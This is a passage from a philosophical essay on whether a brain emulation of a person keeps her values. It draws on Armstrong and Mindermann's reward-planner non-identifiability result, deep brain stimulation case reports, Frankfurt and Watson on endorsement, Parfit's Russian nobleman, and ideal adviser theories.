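The same difficulty arises when someone tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that even perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour is not enough. The paper was about AI systems that learn human preferences by watching people, but its result applies equally to anyone trying to infer Ana's values from her choices or her emulation's.

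They describe a person's behaviour as the product of two things. The reward, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns wants into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and must infer the planner p and the reward R from it. But for any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward.

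Suppose Ana's manager asks whether she has checked a report. She hasn't, and she says so. Here are three explanations.

| Explanation | Value of telling the truth | Value of lying | How Ana chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner with reward R | +1 | −1 | Takes the option she values most | Tells the truth |
| Perverse planner with reward −R | −1 | +1 | Takes the option she values least | Tells the truth |
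| Fixed habit with no reward | 0 | 0 | Tells the truth whatever the values are | Tells the truth |

The perverse Ana longs to lie and always does the opposite of what she wants. Further observation cannot rule out this absurd-sounding possibility, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves her choice in every situation unchanged, just as two minus signs cancel out. Asking Ana what she wants doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. A perverse Ana who wanted to tell us that she loves lying would say that she loves honesty.

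The three explanations are equally good for predicting Ana, but they have different consequences if someone changes one of the components. Suppose engineers give her emulation a better planner, one that always chooses the most valued option, and leave the reward alone. The emulation with reward R keeps telling the truth, the one with reward −R starts lying, and the one with no reward has no reason to do either. Gap-filling could accidentally cause a milder version of this if the copied parts supplied Ana's desires and the trained parts supplied a different way of acting on them.

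### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

One way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest, as scientists often do, and the perverse Ana seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it.

If the shortest program for Ana's whole policy is a million lines long, any pair of planner and reward that explains her behaviour must be about that long or longer, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy. The habit explanation consists of those million lines plus a short instruction to follow them whatever the reward, so it is almost as short as an explanation can be. The perverse explanation only adds a couple of minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are nearly equal in length, and we cannot distinguish what Ana wants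 from its exact opposite by preferring shorter programs.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it has to specify which of Ana's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would need thousands of details like this. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so knowing the policy is not enough to identify the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that the sensible explanation is longer, but they call this a conjecture. They prove their results about the habit and the reversed reward, assuming only a reasonable programming language.

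In everyday life, we can easily tell that Ana values honesty. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions people share about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. So an observer who says that Ana and her emulation share a value, and not just a pattern of choices, has added such assumptions to the evidence.

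### Copying the mechanism instead

An emulation project might seem to avoid this problem because it does not have to infer Ana's values. If it copies the mechanism that produces her choices, it copies her wants and her planner together, and nobody has to separate them. Similarly, a program that emulates an old games console reproduces the logic of the hardware, so it can run a game correctly even if its programmers have never played it. For this reason, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the behaviour of a faithful emulation as "trustworthy by construction".

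This is the best answer to the puzzle about rewards and planners, and it fits how we treat other people. In the debate about emulation research, the critic argued that we can expect future generations to share our values because they will be human, but that we can't expect this of a mind designed from scratch. Parents can raise a kind child without a theory of kindness, although not every child turns out kind.

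But the answer only works if the builders know what matters and copy all of it, including the slow processes behind learning. Brown, a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, says there is no scientific consensus on what would be "good enough". The builders also need rules for each type of neuron derived from measurements of neurons rather than from the behaviour they hope to see. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, expects that getting this far would require understanding the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build a brain-like AI without emulating anyone. If so, copying a brain without understanding it is not a realistic shortcut.

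Gap-filling undermines the answer because the engineers choose the trained parts for their effect on behaviour. Many different mechanisms could have the same effect, so the engineers are in the same position as an observer who knows only what Ana does. Similarly, someone could restore a damaged contract by inventing clauses that fit everything the two parties had done so far, and the restored contract might still require something quite different from the original in the next dispute.

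Some gap-filling is much less risky than this. Engineers could train a model of one type of neuron on laboratory measurements of how real neurons of that type change after receiving certain inputs for a certain time. This is still machine learning, but it aims to reproduce the mechanism itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many would be needed. Engineers will be strongly tempted to train on overall behaviour instead, because behavioural data is cheap to collect. A project that wants people to trust its emulation should therefore disclose which parts it trained and what data it used.

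### Whether dispositions to learn rescue the choice standard

A defender of the choice standard could reply that the thirty-second copy never met it. Ana's choice dispositions include what she would do after a year in a new job, or after reading a book that changed her mind. A copy that learns differently lacks those dispositions from the start, even though nobody has noticed yet.

The formula for matching choices can account for this if we replace the situation s with a history h, which contains the present situation and everything that has happened to the chooser since the scan. The copy meets the standard for a set of histories H if the distance d(h) between its choice probabilities and Ana's stays within the tolerance ε for every h in H. A thirty-second test covers only thirty-second histories. When H includes longer histories, the drifting copy correctly fails.

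This also makes the standard almost impossible to check from outside. If twenty things might or might not happen to Ana in the coming year, there are over a million possible histories (2²⁰), and she can live through at most one of them. Testers can't compare the copy's choices with hers in the others, so they would need evidence that the copy's learning mechanism matches Ana's. Filling gaps with machine learning removes that evidence.

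Adding a person's history does not solve the problem of planners and rewards either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework can treat the whole history as part of the present situation, so the result also covers people who learn. An Ana who comes to value honesty more each year has a perverse twin who comes to hate it more each year but acts against that feeling. This matters a great deal to anyone who plans to make the copy more intelligent, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the copy to behave like Ana and will never modify it.

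Even perfect copying would leave a problem, because Ana's dispositions to change her mind include bad ones. She might stop giving to a charity because she learns that it is a fraud, or because a year of flattery has made her selfish. The copy would respond to both the evidence and the flattery as she would. The choice standard counts both responses as faithful, but Ana might stand by only one of them if she thought it over.

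## Patients whose preferences change under brain stimulation: judging by reflective endorsement

The endorsement standard is meant to separate changes Ana would stand by on reflection, such as ending her support for a fraudulent charity, from changes she would not, such as becoming selfish through flattery. But whatever changed the emulation's desires may also have changed how it reflects.

Doctors already face this problem with deep brain stimulation. Surgeons place electrodes in a patient's brain and connect them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest, which doctors can adjust wirelessly or switch off. Tens of thousands of people have had the treatment for Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, according to *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018). The current changed what a few of them wanted, and their doctors could compare the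 same person with the stimulation on and off.

These patients only partly resemble a faulty emulation. They keep their own brains and memories, and because they are ill, their condition without stimulation is not a healthy baseline. They are most like an emulation that is accurate except for one small trained part, such as a substitute for a few of the neurons behind human drives.

### Two patients

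*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, when he was 59, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. With the help of behavioural therapy, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild) within six months. He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version of himself.

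Music had never been important to him, and for decades he had liked the same Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He then listened almost exclusively to Cash and bought all his CDs and DVDs. He would walk up and down the room to the songs, feeling like the hero of a film, and even after years he never tired of them. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

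Mantione and colleagues considered whether Mr. B.'s listening was a new compulsion. They thought not, because anxiety did not drive him to listen and he felt no discomfort when someone stopped him. They also suggest that his new confidence may have drawn him to music that suited it. With the stimulation on, he endorsed both the music and himself as someone who liked it. With it off, his old taste returned and he went back to the Rolling Stones. This shows that his preference changed, but not that he disapproved of liking Cash. The case report does not record what he then thought of his Cash collection.

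The second patient had far more at stake. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had received electrodes three years earlier in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating the disease. Stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgment returned, but he could not leave his bed.

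Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the range of usable settings between these extremes narrowed as the patient's disease progressed, until none was left. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but reasonably mobile. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent. He chose the ward and was admitted under a legal commitment, in accordance with his own wishes.

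He seems to have been clear-headed when he chose a life with movement and mania over a life with neither. That choice doesn't show that he endorsed his manic self, with its debts and grandiose plans, any more than accepting chemotherapy shows that a person endorses the nausea. According to Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Felicitas Kraemer took his decision to be mainly about authenticity, meaning living as one's true self, while Walter Glannon discussed it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds such interpretations somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer's rests on one patient's testimony. That seems fair, since the case reports could fit either a man who felt more himself when manic or one who simply wanted to walk.

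However, his choice was unusually well informed because, as Pugh (2019) points out in *No going back?*, he had already lived in both states. Pugh describes the onset of mania as a "transformative experience", the philosopher Laurie Paul's term for an experience that is radically new to a person and fundamentally changes them. People normally have to decide about such an experience without knowing what it will be like, as Ana would before her scan.

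### How common such changes are

Most people who have deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease do well. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) say that in comparatively rare cases, patients report feeling alienated from themselves or seem to undergo radical personality changes. Richter quotes patients from a 2006 study who said they felt like a robot or an "electric doll". Other patients say the treatment gave them back their true selves by removing the disease.

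Striking case reports cannot show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many uneventful cases went unpublished. Leentjens and colleagues warn of publication bias in this field, where doctors increasingly justify new psychiatric uses with single cases and small series. They mention a proposal for central registers of every patient treated for a condition where brain stimulation is still experimental. They also question the attention ethicists give to patients whose behaviour changed dramatically. Other researchers think the field has been too reluctant to admit the problem. Donatus Cyron's article on mental side effects is subtitled "The Futility of Denial" and appears in Christen and Müller's collection *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation* (2017).

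Both complaints could be right, since journals may overrepresent dramatic changes and clinics may miss subtle ones. Asking patients whether they feel different would not settle the matter, because someone who is content with their changed values has little reason to report a problem. Mr. B.'s change in musical taste had an unusually good control condition, because his stimulator's batteries sometimes ran out and his taste could be compared with and without stimulation.

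Leentjens and colleagues do not consider a change in someone's character or self-image wrong in itself, since divorce and bereavement also cause such changes. They think the important question is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. That is a sensible question for a doctor to ask, but as a test of whether values have survived, it has the same weakness as a survey, because the change may affect the patient's answer.

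### Frankfurt's account and Watson's objection

The most influential account of endorsement comes from a 1971 article by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt started from desires about desires, like a smoker's wish that the craving would go away. The most important kind is a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict desires the drug but has a second-order volition not to be moved by that desire. If the addict takes the drug anyway, the addict's will is not free because it is not the will the addict wants to have, according to Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt. Frankfurt calls someone a "wanton" if they have desires but do not care which of them moves them to act.

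This account deals well with one of the cases that Pugh and colleagues discuss. Stimulation made a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease insistently demand sex from his partner. Afterwards he would return to his normal self and face having been unable to control urges he did not want. The device gave him a new desire, but he repudiated it, as the unwilling addict repudiates his craving. Mr. B. is different in Frankfurt's terms, because he wanted to hear Johnny Cash and was happy to be moved by that desire.

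Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is only one more desire. Suppose Ana wants to keep her money but also wants not to act on that desire. Calling the second desire "higher" does not explain why it should count as her own view any more than the first. If its authority depends on a third desire, the third will need a fourth, and so on without end.

Philosophers have tried several ways of stopping this regress:

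| Philosopher | What makes a motive the person's own | How an altered mind could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | It agrees with the person's judgment of what is worth doing | The alteration changes the judgment |
| Frankfurt, first reply | The person has made a decisive commitment to it | The person makes the commitment after the alteration |
| Frankfurt, later reply | The person is satisfied with it, without restlessness or resistance | The alteration removes the resistance |
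| Michael Bratman | It fits the person's long-term plans and policies | The person forms new plans, or the alteration changes the old ones |

The first two columns follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) and its notes. According to that entry, it is doubtful that any of these replies fully succeeds, because people can step back from their own judgments and plans just as they can from their cravings. The desire to govern oneself seems to be the only attitude that nobody could disown, but it may lie behind everything a person does, so it cannot identify which motives are truly theirs.

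The table's third column is more worrying for anyone who wants to test a copy. Apathy, for example, sometimes follows stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, and patients lose interest in things that used to matter to them. Pugh and colleagues imagine a patient who wants to continue the treatment because, being apathetic, they don't care about its broader effects, including the apathy. Such a patient would feel no restlessness or resistance and so would easily meet Frankfurt's later condition. Pugh and colleagues think such changes are worse than unwanted urges, because a patient can weigh an urge against the benefits of treatment, but altered values distort that weighing.

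### Whether approving of one's own changes means anything

In a 2025 online debate about a proposal to use emulations to make AI safe, a commenter predicted that a copy running much faster than its original would soon have different values, since even ten years of ordinary life had changed the commenter's own. The proposal's author replied that people usually endorse how their values change, so such changes are not necessarily bad.

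The commenter was unimpressed, because people who have the new values will naturally endorse the changes. By the commenter's rough estimate, about 70% of this approval is tautological, since people value what they currently value. Another 20% comes from the habit of justifying past decisions and making them look more consistent than they were. Only the last 10% is real agreement over time, where the earlier self would also have said that the new values were better.

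The percentages are guesses, but an example shows the reasoning behind the largest one. Suppose Ana's values rate a life of giving at 10 and a life of keeping the money at 2, and a fault in her emulation swaps the two numbers. If asked whether the change was an improvement, the emulation would say it is now 8 points better off, while Ana would say it is 8 points worse off. Both would be calculating correctly from their own values. The emulation would have been just as pleased with almost any other values that rated themselves highly, so its approval is almost no evidence that these values are Ana's.

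The proposer answered that they still felt protective towards the person they had been 10 or 15 years earlier, and found it hard to imagine hating that person. They also argued that minds become much more stable after childhood. The commenter replied that preferences continue to shift over decades, that adults are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years, and that a version of oneself after centuries of value drift might be horrifying. Stability would help by limiting how much people change, but it wouldn't make their approval of the changes any better as evidence.

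"Tautology" is slightly too strong, though, because the 70-year-old man did not approve of his new urges, and plenty of people dislike how age or a job has changed them. This can happen whenever a change affects some of a person's values but not the ones they use to judge themselves. Testers should therefore ask an emulation whether it approves of its own desires, since disapproval is a useful warning, but they should give approval much less weight.

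*The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes a hypothetical patient who embraces her changed desires and asks for more treatment while the current is on, but is horrified and withdraws her consent when it stops. Listening to her more carefully in either state would not resolve the conflict. The article adds that if the electrodes stimulate a part of the brain involved in reward, a patient who keeps choosing stimulation may not be expressing any deep-seated value. Mr. B.'s electrodes were in such a region, so even his enthusiasm for "Mr. B. II" is hard to interpret.

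### What the standard has to compare

"The emulation endorses its own values" and "the emulation endorses what the original would have endorsed" are different claims. Let C be the values that currently motivate the emulation, E the values it endorses after reflection, and O the values that Ana, as she was at the scan, would endorse after reflection. The first claim is that E includes everything in C, and the second is that E and O are the same, or close enough. Four possible emulations of Ana show that neither claim implies the other. Suppose that Ana, on reflection, would endorse giving a tenth of her income.

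| What the emulation is like | Does it endorse its own values? | Does it endorse what Ana would? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a tenth and believes it should | Yes | Yes |
| Gives nothing and thinks that charity is for fools | Yes | No |
| Gambles the money away and is ashamed of wanting to | No | Yes |
| Gives a tenth because it feels pity, and wishes it felt none | No | No |

The endorsement standard must mean the second claim. If it meant the first, the contented miser would pass, and so would any other altered mind that was at peace with itself. A thorough alteration would pass more easily than a partial one, because no old values would remain to conflict with the new ones.

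Oddly, the gambling emulation passes the standard even when the standard is read correctly. Its considered values are Ana's, but it can't live up to them. Whether that counts as keeping Ana's values depends on whether one cares about her ideals or her conduct. Anyone planning to trust the emulation with money would also have to look at its choices.

The second claim is harder to check because it requires knowing O. Doctors can switch off a patient's stimulator and ask, but the person who answers is not exactly the person from before the operation. Pugh notes that inserting the electrodes can damage a little tissue, and that more than four years of stimulation may reorganise the brain in ways that last after it stops. The underlying disease may also have progressed.

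How testers could check an emulation's values depends on when the change happened. If the emulation went wrong after months of running, engineers could restart it from the state saved on its first day and ask that version the same questions. If the fault was in the scan or in a part trained to fill a gap, every saved state would contain it, and there would be no unaltered version to ask. Then, unless Ana was still alive, testers would have to work out her considered values from her writing and from people who knew her.

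Ana's friends would probably judge her too favorably. Pugh and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people tend to identify someone's "true self" with that person's good features, especially the morally good ones. Her friends might therefore dismiss an unkind emulation as "not really her" and accept an unusually kind one too quickly. But suppose Ana held a grudge against a former business partner and would have stood by it however long she reflected. An emulation that had forgiven the partner would be nicer than Ana, but in this respect it would fail the standard of reflective endorsement.

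Pugh and colleagues apply the same principle to anorexia. They argue that long-term sufferers may have built a coherent character around the desire for an extremely low weight, and that an observer has to examine how this desire fits with their other values instead of rejecting it for its content. They disagree with writers who hold that such a desire can never be authentic because it is part of the illness.

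### Endorsement with an acceptable history

Some philosophers think that a person's endorsement of a desire is not enough to make it their own, and that how they came to have the desire also matters. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues describe the dispute using the philosopher Alfred Mele's terms. "Internalists" think a desire is a person's own if it passes the right kind of scrutiny by that person. "Externalists", including Mele and John Christman, also require the desire to have an acceptable causal history. Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) similarly distinguishes theories about the structure of someone's desires, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, from theories about the procedure that produced them.

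Christman's condition is roughly that the person did not resist the process that gave them the desire, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, and that nothing impaired their ability to reflect at the time. Mele is especially concerned with influences that bypass people's capacity to control their mental lives. Richter discusses an example of Mele's in which someone brainwashes a good person into doing something bad. The victim acts intentionally and has beliefs and desires that fit the act, but few of us would hold the victim morally responsible.

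The condition works well for the Parkinson's patient. Anything he endorsed while manic fails it, because the stimulation directly produced the mania and damaged his judgment. His choice of the psychiatric ward passes because he made it with the stimulation off, when he was competent and knew both lives from experience. Both options were terrible, but nobody had tampered with the reasoning he used to choose between them.

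Mr. B. is a harder case. His love of Johnny Cash came from an electric current and a chance encounter with the radio, not from his own reasoning, so it seems to fail Mele's test. But the current also gave him much of his relief from obsessions and compulsions. A rule against every influence that bypasses reasoning would disqualify his recovery as well as his new taste in music. The obvious difference is that he agreed to the operation to get rid of his compulsions, but could hardly have agreed to become a Johnny Cash fan.

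Christman's test gives a different answer about the music, because Mr. B. would probably not have resisted a harmless new pleasure. But the test adds something only if we ask the right version of him. Asking Mr. B. II whether he would have resisted repeats the near-tautology from the online debate. We have to ask Mr. B. as he was when he signed the consent form, or at least as he is when the stimulator's batteries are flat.

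The historical condition should apply to the differences between Ana's values and her emulation's, and to what caused those differences. Engineers installed all of the emulation's values by loading a file into a computer, so if values from such a source never counted, even a flawless copy would fail the condition. It is more sensible to say that the emulation's honesty has the right history, because it goes back through the scan to Ana's own life, just as a faithful photocopy of a will still expresses the wishes of the person who wrote it. Ana became honest by growing up, making mistakes and thinking about them, and the emulation's honesty comes from that same process.

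Suppose that after a year the emulation stops giving to charity and defends this calmly and at length. Here are three ways it could have reached that point.

In the first case, the emulation read several careful studies showing that the charities it supported did no good, and it found no better charities. Its concern for other people is unchanged and is why the studies mattered to it. In the second case, a trained component that replaces missing neurons has slowly weakened the emulation's response to other people's distress. It has read the same studies and quotes them accurately, but it would have stopped giving even if it hadn't read them. In the third case, the emulation's owners have spent the year telling it that it is a genius whose comfort matters more than anyone else's.

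Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu propose that a change of values is authentic if the person can make sense of it in terms of values they already held. Their example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts persuade him to be generous by showing him that he will die alone and despised, which he already thought was bad. On this view, people can replace many or even all of their values over time, but only gradually, because each change has to make sense in terms of values they still hold.

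This fits the first history, and it explains why reading and argument usually seem more acceptable as causes of change than drugs or electrodes. It also answers a circularity that Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope noticed in theories of endorsement. Reflection can show which values are really yours only if you already know that the reflection is really yours. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu reply that one can trace the reflection back through a series of intelligible changes, without finding an unchanging core. They admit that this gives no easy answer when one person has two coherent selves with opposed values.

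However, the reasons an emulation gives for a change may not be what caused it, even if they make sense. In the second history, the emulation can explain its conversion as intelligibly as in the first. Engineers would have to test the cause, and in principle they could do so better than any doctor. They could go back to the saved state from the first day, replace the suspect part, supply the same studies and see whether the emulation still stopped giving. If it did, the studies were probably enough to change its mind, but if it kept giving, the fault had caused the change. This experiment needs an accurate replacement for the missing neurons, which engineers would presumably have used already if they had one. Without it, they could at least make small changes to the part and check whether the emulation still reached the same conclusion.

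The flattery is a different kind of problem because there is no faulty part to replace. It works through normal human psychology, and Ana might have succumbed to it too. To exclude it, someone has to say which ordinary influences are acceptable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this is very hard to do without assuming the notion of self-government that the condition was meant to explain. Indoctrination that leaves people unable to question their beliefs is easy to rule out, but it is harder to decide whether the influence of a persuasive friend or a comfortable salary is acceptable.

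Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu mention one way of drawing the line, proposed by the philosopher David DeGrazia, which excludes influences that the person would find alienating on careful reflection. But after a year of praise, the emulation may not find the praise alienating. Ana could still be asked beforehand which influences she would accept. She might say that she is willing to be changed by evidence, friends and hardship, but not by people who profit from her vanity. Her answer would be useful even if she could not foresee everything that might happen to her copy.

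## Parfit's Russian nobleman: judging by the original's approval

Before her scan, Ana can judge the values her emulation might end up with, as well as say which influences she would accept. Under the approval standard, the emulation's values count as hers if she would approve of them once suitably informed. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the best-known case of someone judging a later self in this way.

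### The promise

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he loses them. He asks her to let him revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

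Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly believe that her husband can't release her from her promise. On Parfit's theory, a person's survival over time consists of stronger or weaker psychological links, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. When these links become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as we divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. The wife made her promise to the young socialist. If he is gone, nobody can release her from it, and she is like someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children.

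Parfit acknowledges that most people believe anyone of sound mind can waive any promise made to them. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, your friend may ignore your begging, but only because addiction clouds your judgment. A general who orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to disregard any later order can still call it off. The Prindle Institute's *Bill Gates and the Ethics of Personal Pledges* gives the example of someone who pledges to get up at six but can drop the pledge at midnight on realising how little sleep they would get. The middle-aged Russian is neither addicted nor confused, so on this view he can keep the land if his wife agrees.

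Other philosophers have defended the later self's authority. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time, even if Parfit is right about the metaphysics. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's principles to criticize the example. If one self cannot bind another by a promise, the young man had no right to sign away a later self's inheritance. The wife has also changed in twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if the husband's change of self resembles a death, she is now his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

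Beck's objection about the inheritance seems the strongest of these, but it is about who may decide what happens to the land. Nobody in the dispute denies that the young man would disapprove of what he became. Parfit's first version of the story, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), makes it easier to see that disapproving of a successor is separate from regarding him as a new self. In that version the young man speaks only of "his later self" and doesn't use the word "corrupted", so he could regard his successor as a new self and still welcome him.

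### From the nobleman to an emulation

Ana at the time of the scan is like the young nobleman, and her emulation is like the middle-aged one. Anyone who can keep power from the emulation, such as a trustee who controls its access to Ana's money, is like the wife. Ana might instruct the trustee to cut the emulation off if it ever gives up her ideals, however well it argues.

The comparison fails in several ways. The young Russian has one successor, whereas Ana has two if the scan leaves her alive: the emulation and her own older self. Twenty years later, the older Ana can't simply speak for the Ana who was scanned, because both successors might have become cynical and approve of each other. Korsgaard's practical argument is also weaker here, since Ana and her emulation can pursue different plans at the same time.

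Beck's objection is also somewhat weaker here. The young Russian took away land that would otherwise have belonged to his later self, but Ana's money is still hers, and people may attach conditions to what they give. Her authority doesn't obviously extend beyond setting those conditions. If the emulation is a person, it doesn't need her permission to change its mind, although it may lose the money if it does.

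### What "Ana would approve" leaves open

A claim that Ana would approve of her emulation is incomplete until someone specifies what she is judging, which Ana is the judge, and what she knows.

| Open parameter | Main options | How the choice could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Object of approval | The emulation's values, its acts, or its having power | Ana may admire its values but want nobody, herself included, to run a bank unsupervised |
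| Judge | Ana as she was at the scan, or a better-informed version of her | The informed Ana may forgive a change that shocks the actual one |
| Information | A summary of its values, a record of its acts, its reasons, or some experience of its life | A summary may sound sinister until Ana hears the reasons |

The emulation meets the approval standard if a specified judge would approve of a specified object after taking in specified information. Two people who both say they use the approval standard may therefore be using quite different tests, because they can specify different judges, objects or information.

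Approval of acts is the kind most easily confused with approval of values. An emulation that gives generously to be admired may do everything Ana wants for reasons she despises. The young Russian's instructions mainly concern power. He could have left his later self free to hold any opinions, as long as they never deprived the peasants of their land. Only approval of values shows whether the emulation has kept Ana's values, or at least acceptable ones, so the rest of this section uses "approval" in that sense.

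What Ana would accept also depends on the alternative. She might accept a rather selfish copy if the only other option were no copy, just as the patient with Parkinson's disease accepted mania because he would otherwise have been bedridden. Testers should therefore ask her whether the emulation's values are acceptable in themselves, rather than just better than having no emulation.

### Ideal advisers

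Philosophers have tried to say what "would want if informed" means as part of a theory of what is good for a person. The simplest theory is that whatever I want is good for me. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) gives the standard objection that I may want to drink from a glass because I think it holds water when it holds bleach. We could say instead that what is good for me is what I would want if I knew everything relevant. But suppose I want to see a film and ought to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of me would not want to look it up, because that version would already know.

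Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this by making the informed person an adviser. A+ is a person, A, given full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The test is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for A+. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which Lonnie can't detect, and that milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful.

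The philosopher Michael Smith uses a similar adviser to explain what people have reason to do. In his example, a squash player has just lost badly and longs to hit the winner in the face with the racket. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands. But advice has to suit the person who receives it, including their faults. The actual player is too angry to walk over without hitting the winner, so the rational version would advise leaving the court at once.

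Unlike Railton, Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. That would be awkward for the approval standard, because if everyone's ideal adviser gave the same verdict on an emulation, it would no longer matter whose brain had been scanned. Railton's adviser is the better model here because it keeps more of what is particular to the individual. However, Railton's account concerns what is good for A, so applying it to a copy's values extends it.

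Ana-Plus is an imagined version of Ana who knows exactly how the emulation thinks and how it will behave. On this reading, Ana approves of the emulation's values if Ana-Plus would want Ana to accept them. We consult Ana-Plus because Ana could be mistaken about what the emulation is like. A commenter on the online post *Against Utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who points out that we check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it. Similarly, if only Ana's say-so mattered, there would be nothing to correct. The possibility that she is mistaken is a reason to tell her a great deal about the emulation, but not to make her omniscient.

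### Whether one person can take in all the relevant lives

The most influential objections to ideal advisers come from articles by David Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, Sobel starts from the claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, lose the memory of it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike having lived it, and the procedure might drive the adviser mad. An adviser used to perfection might even decide that someone as limited as the original would be better off dead.

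Sobel also complains of "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so each age will have a differently informed adviser, and these advisers may disagree.

Rosati doubts that such an adviser could exist. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, explains that someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain kind of person. An adviser able to appreciate both would be so changeable that no personality would remain to prefer one of them.

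Much of this depends on how much the adviser has to know. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply to advisers who know everything about their options, but not to advisers who know as much as the person is capable of knowing. The writer Gwern, who outlines Sobel's argument in *Against Utilitarianism*, rejects its assumption that the adviser must never err. Muehlhauser and Williamson similarly distinguish a definition of what is good for someone, which must always give the right answer, from a method of finding out, which can be useful without being perfect. To solve the problem of many voices, they propose a "parliament" of simulated versions of the person, developed from different starting times along different paths, who vote and bargain. This would be circular for an emulation project, because the engineers would need many trustworthy copies of Ana to check one.

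The approval standard demands less than the theories Sobel and Rosati attack, because Ana only has to decide whether one emulation's values are acceptable, not rank every life she might have led. But another of Rosati's objections still applies. Suppose a blunt person freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel for those friends to understand how this hurts them. The blunt person may lack that empathy, and may not care what such a sensitive adviser thinks. Similarly, if Ana-Plus has acquired feelings that Ana never had, Ana could reasonably ask whether the testers have obtained her approval or someone else's.

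### When informing someone changes the values

Rosati's worry is related to the conditional fallacy, which is to explain a fact about someone by what would be true under some condition, when bringing about that condition would change the fact. The film example is a simple case, since giving me the information removes my desire to look it up. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's adviser as a way to avoid the problem. This works in the film case because A+ can still advise A to check the times.

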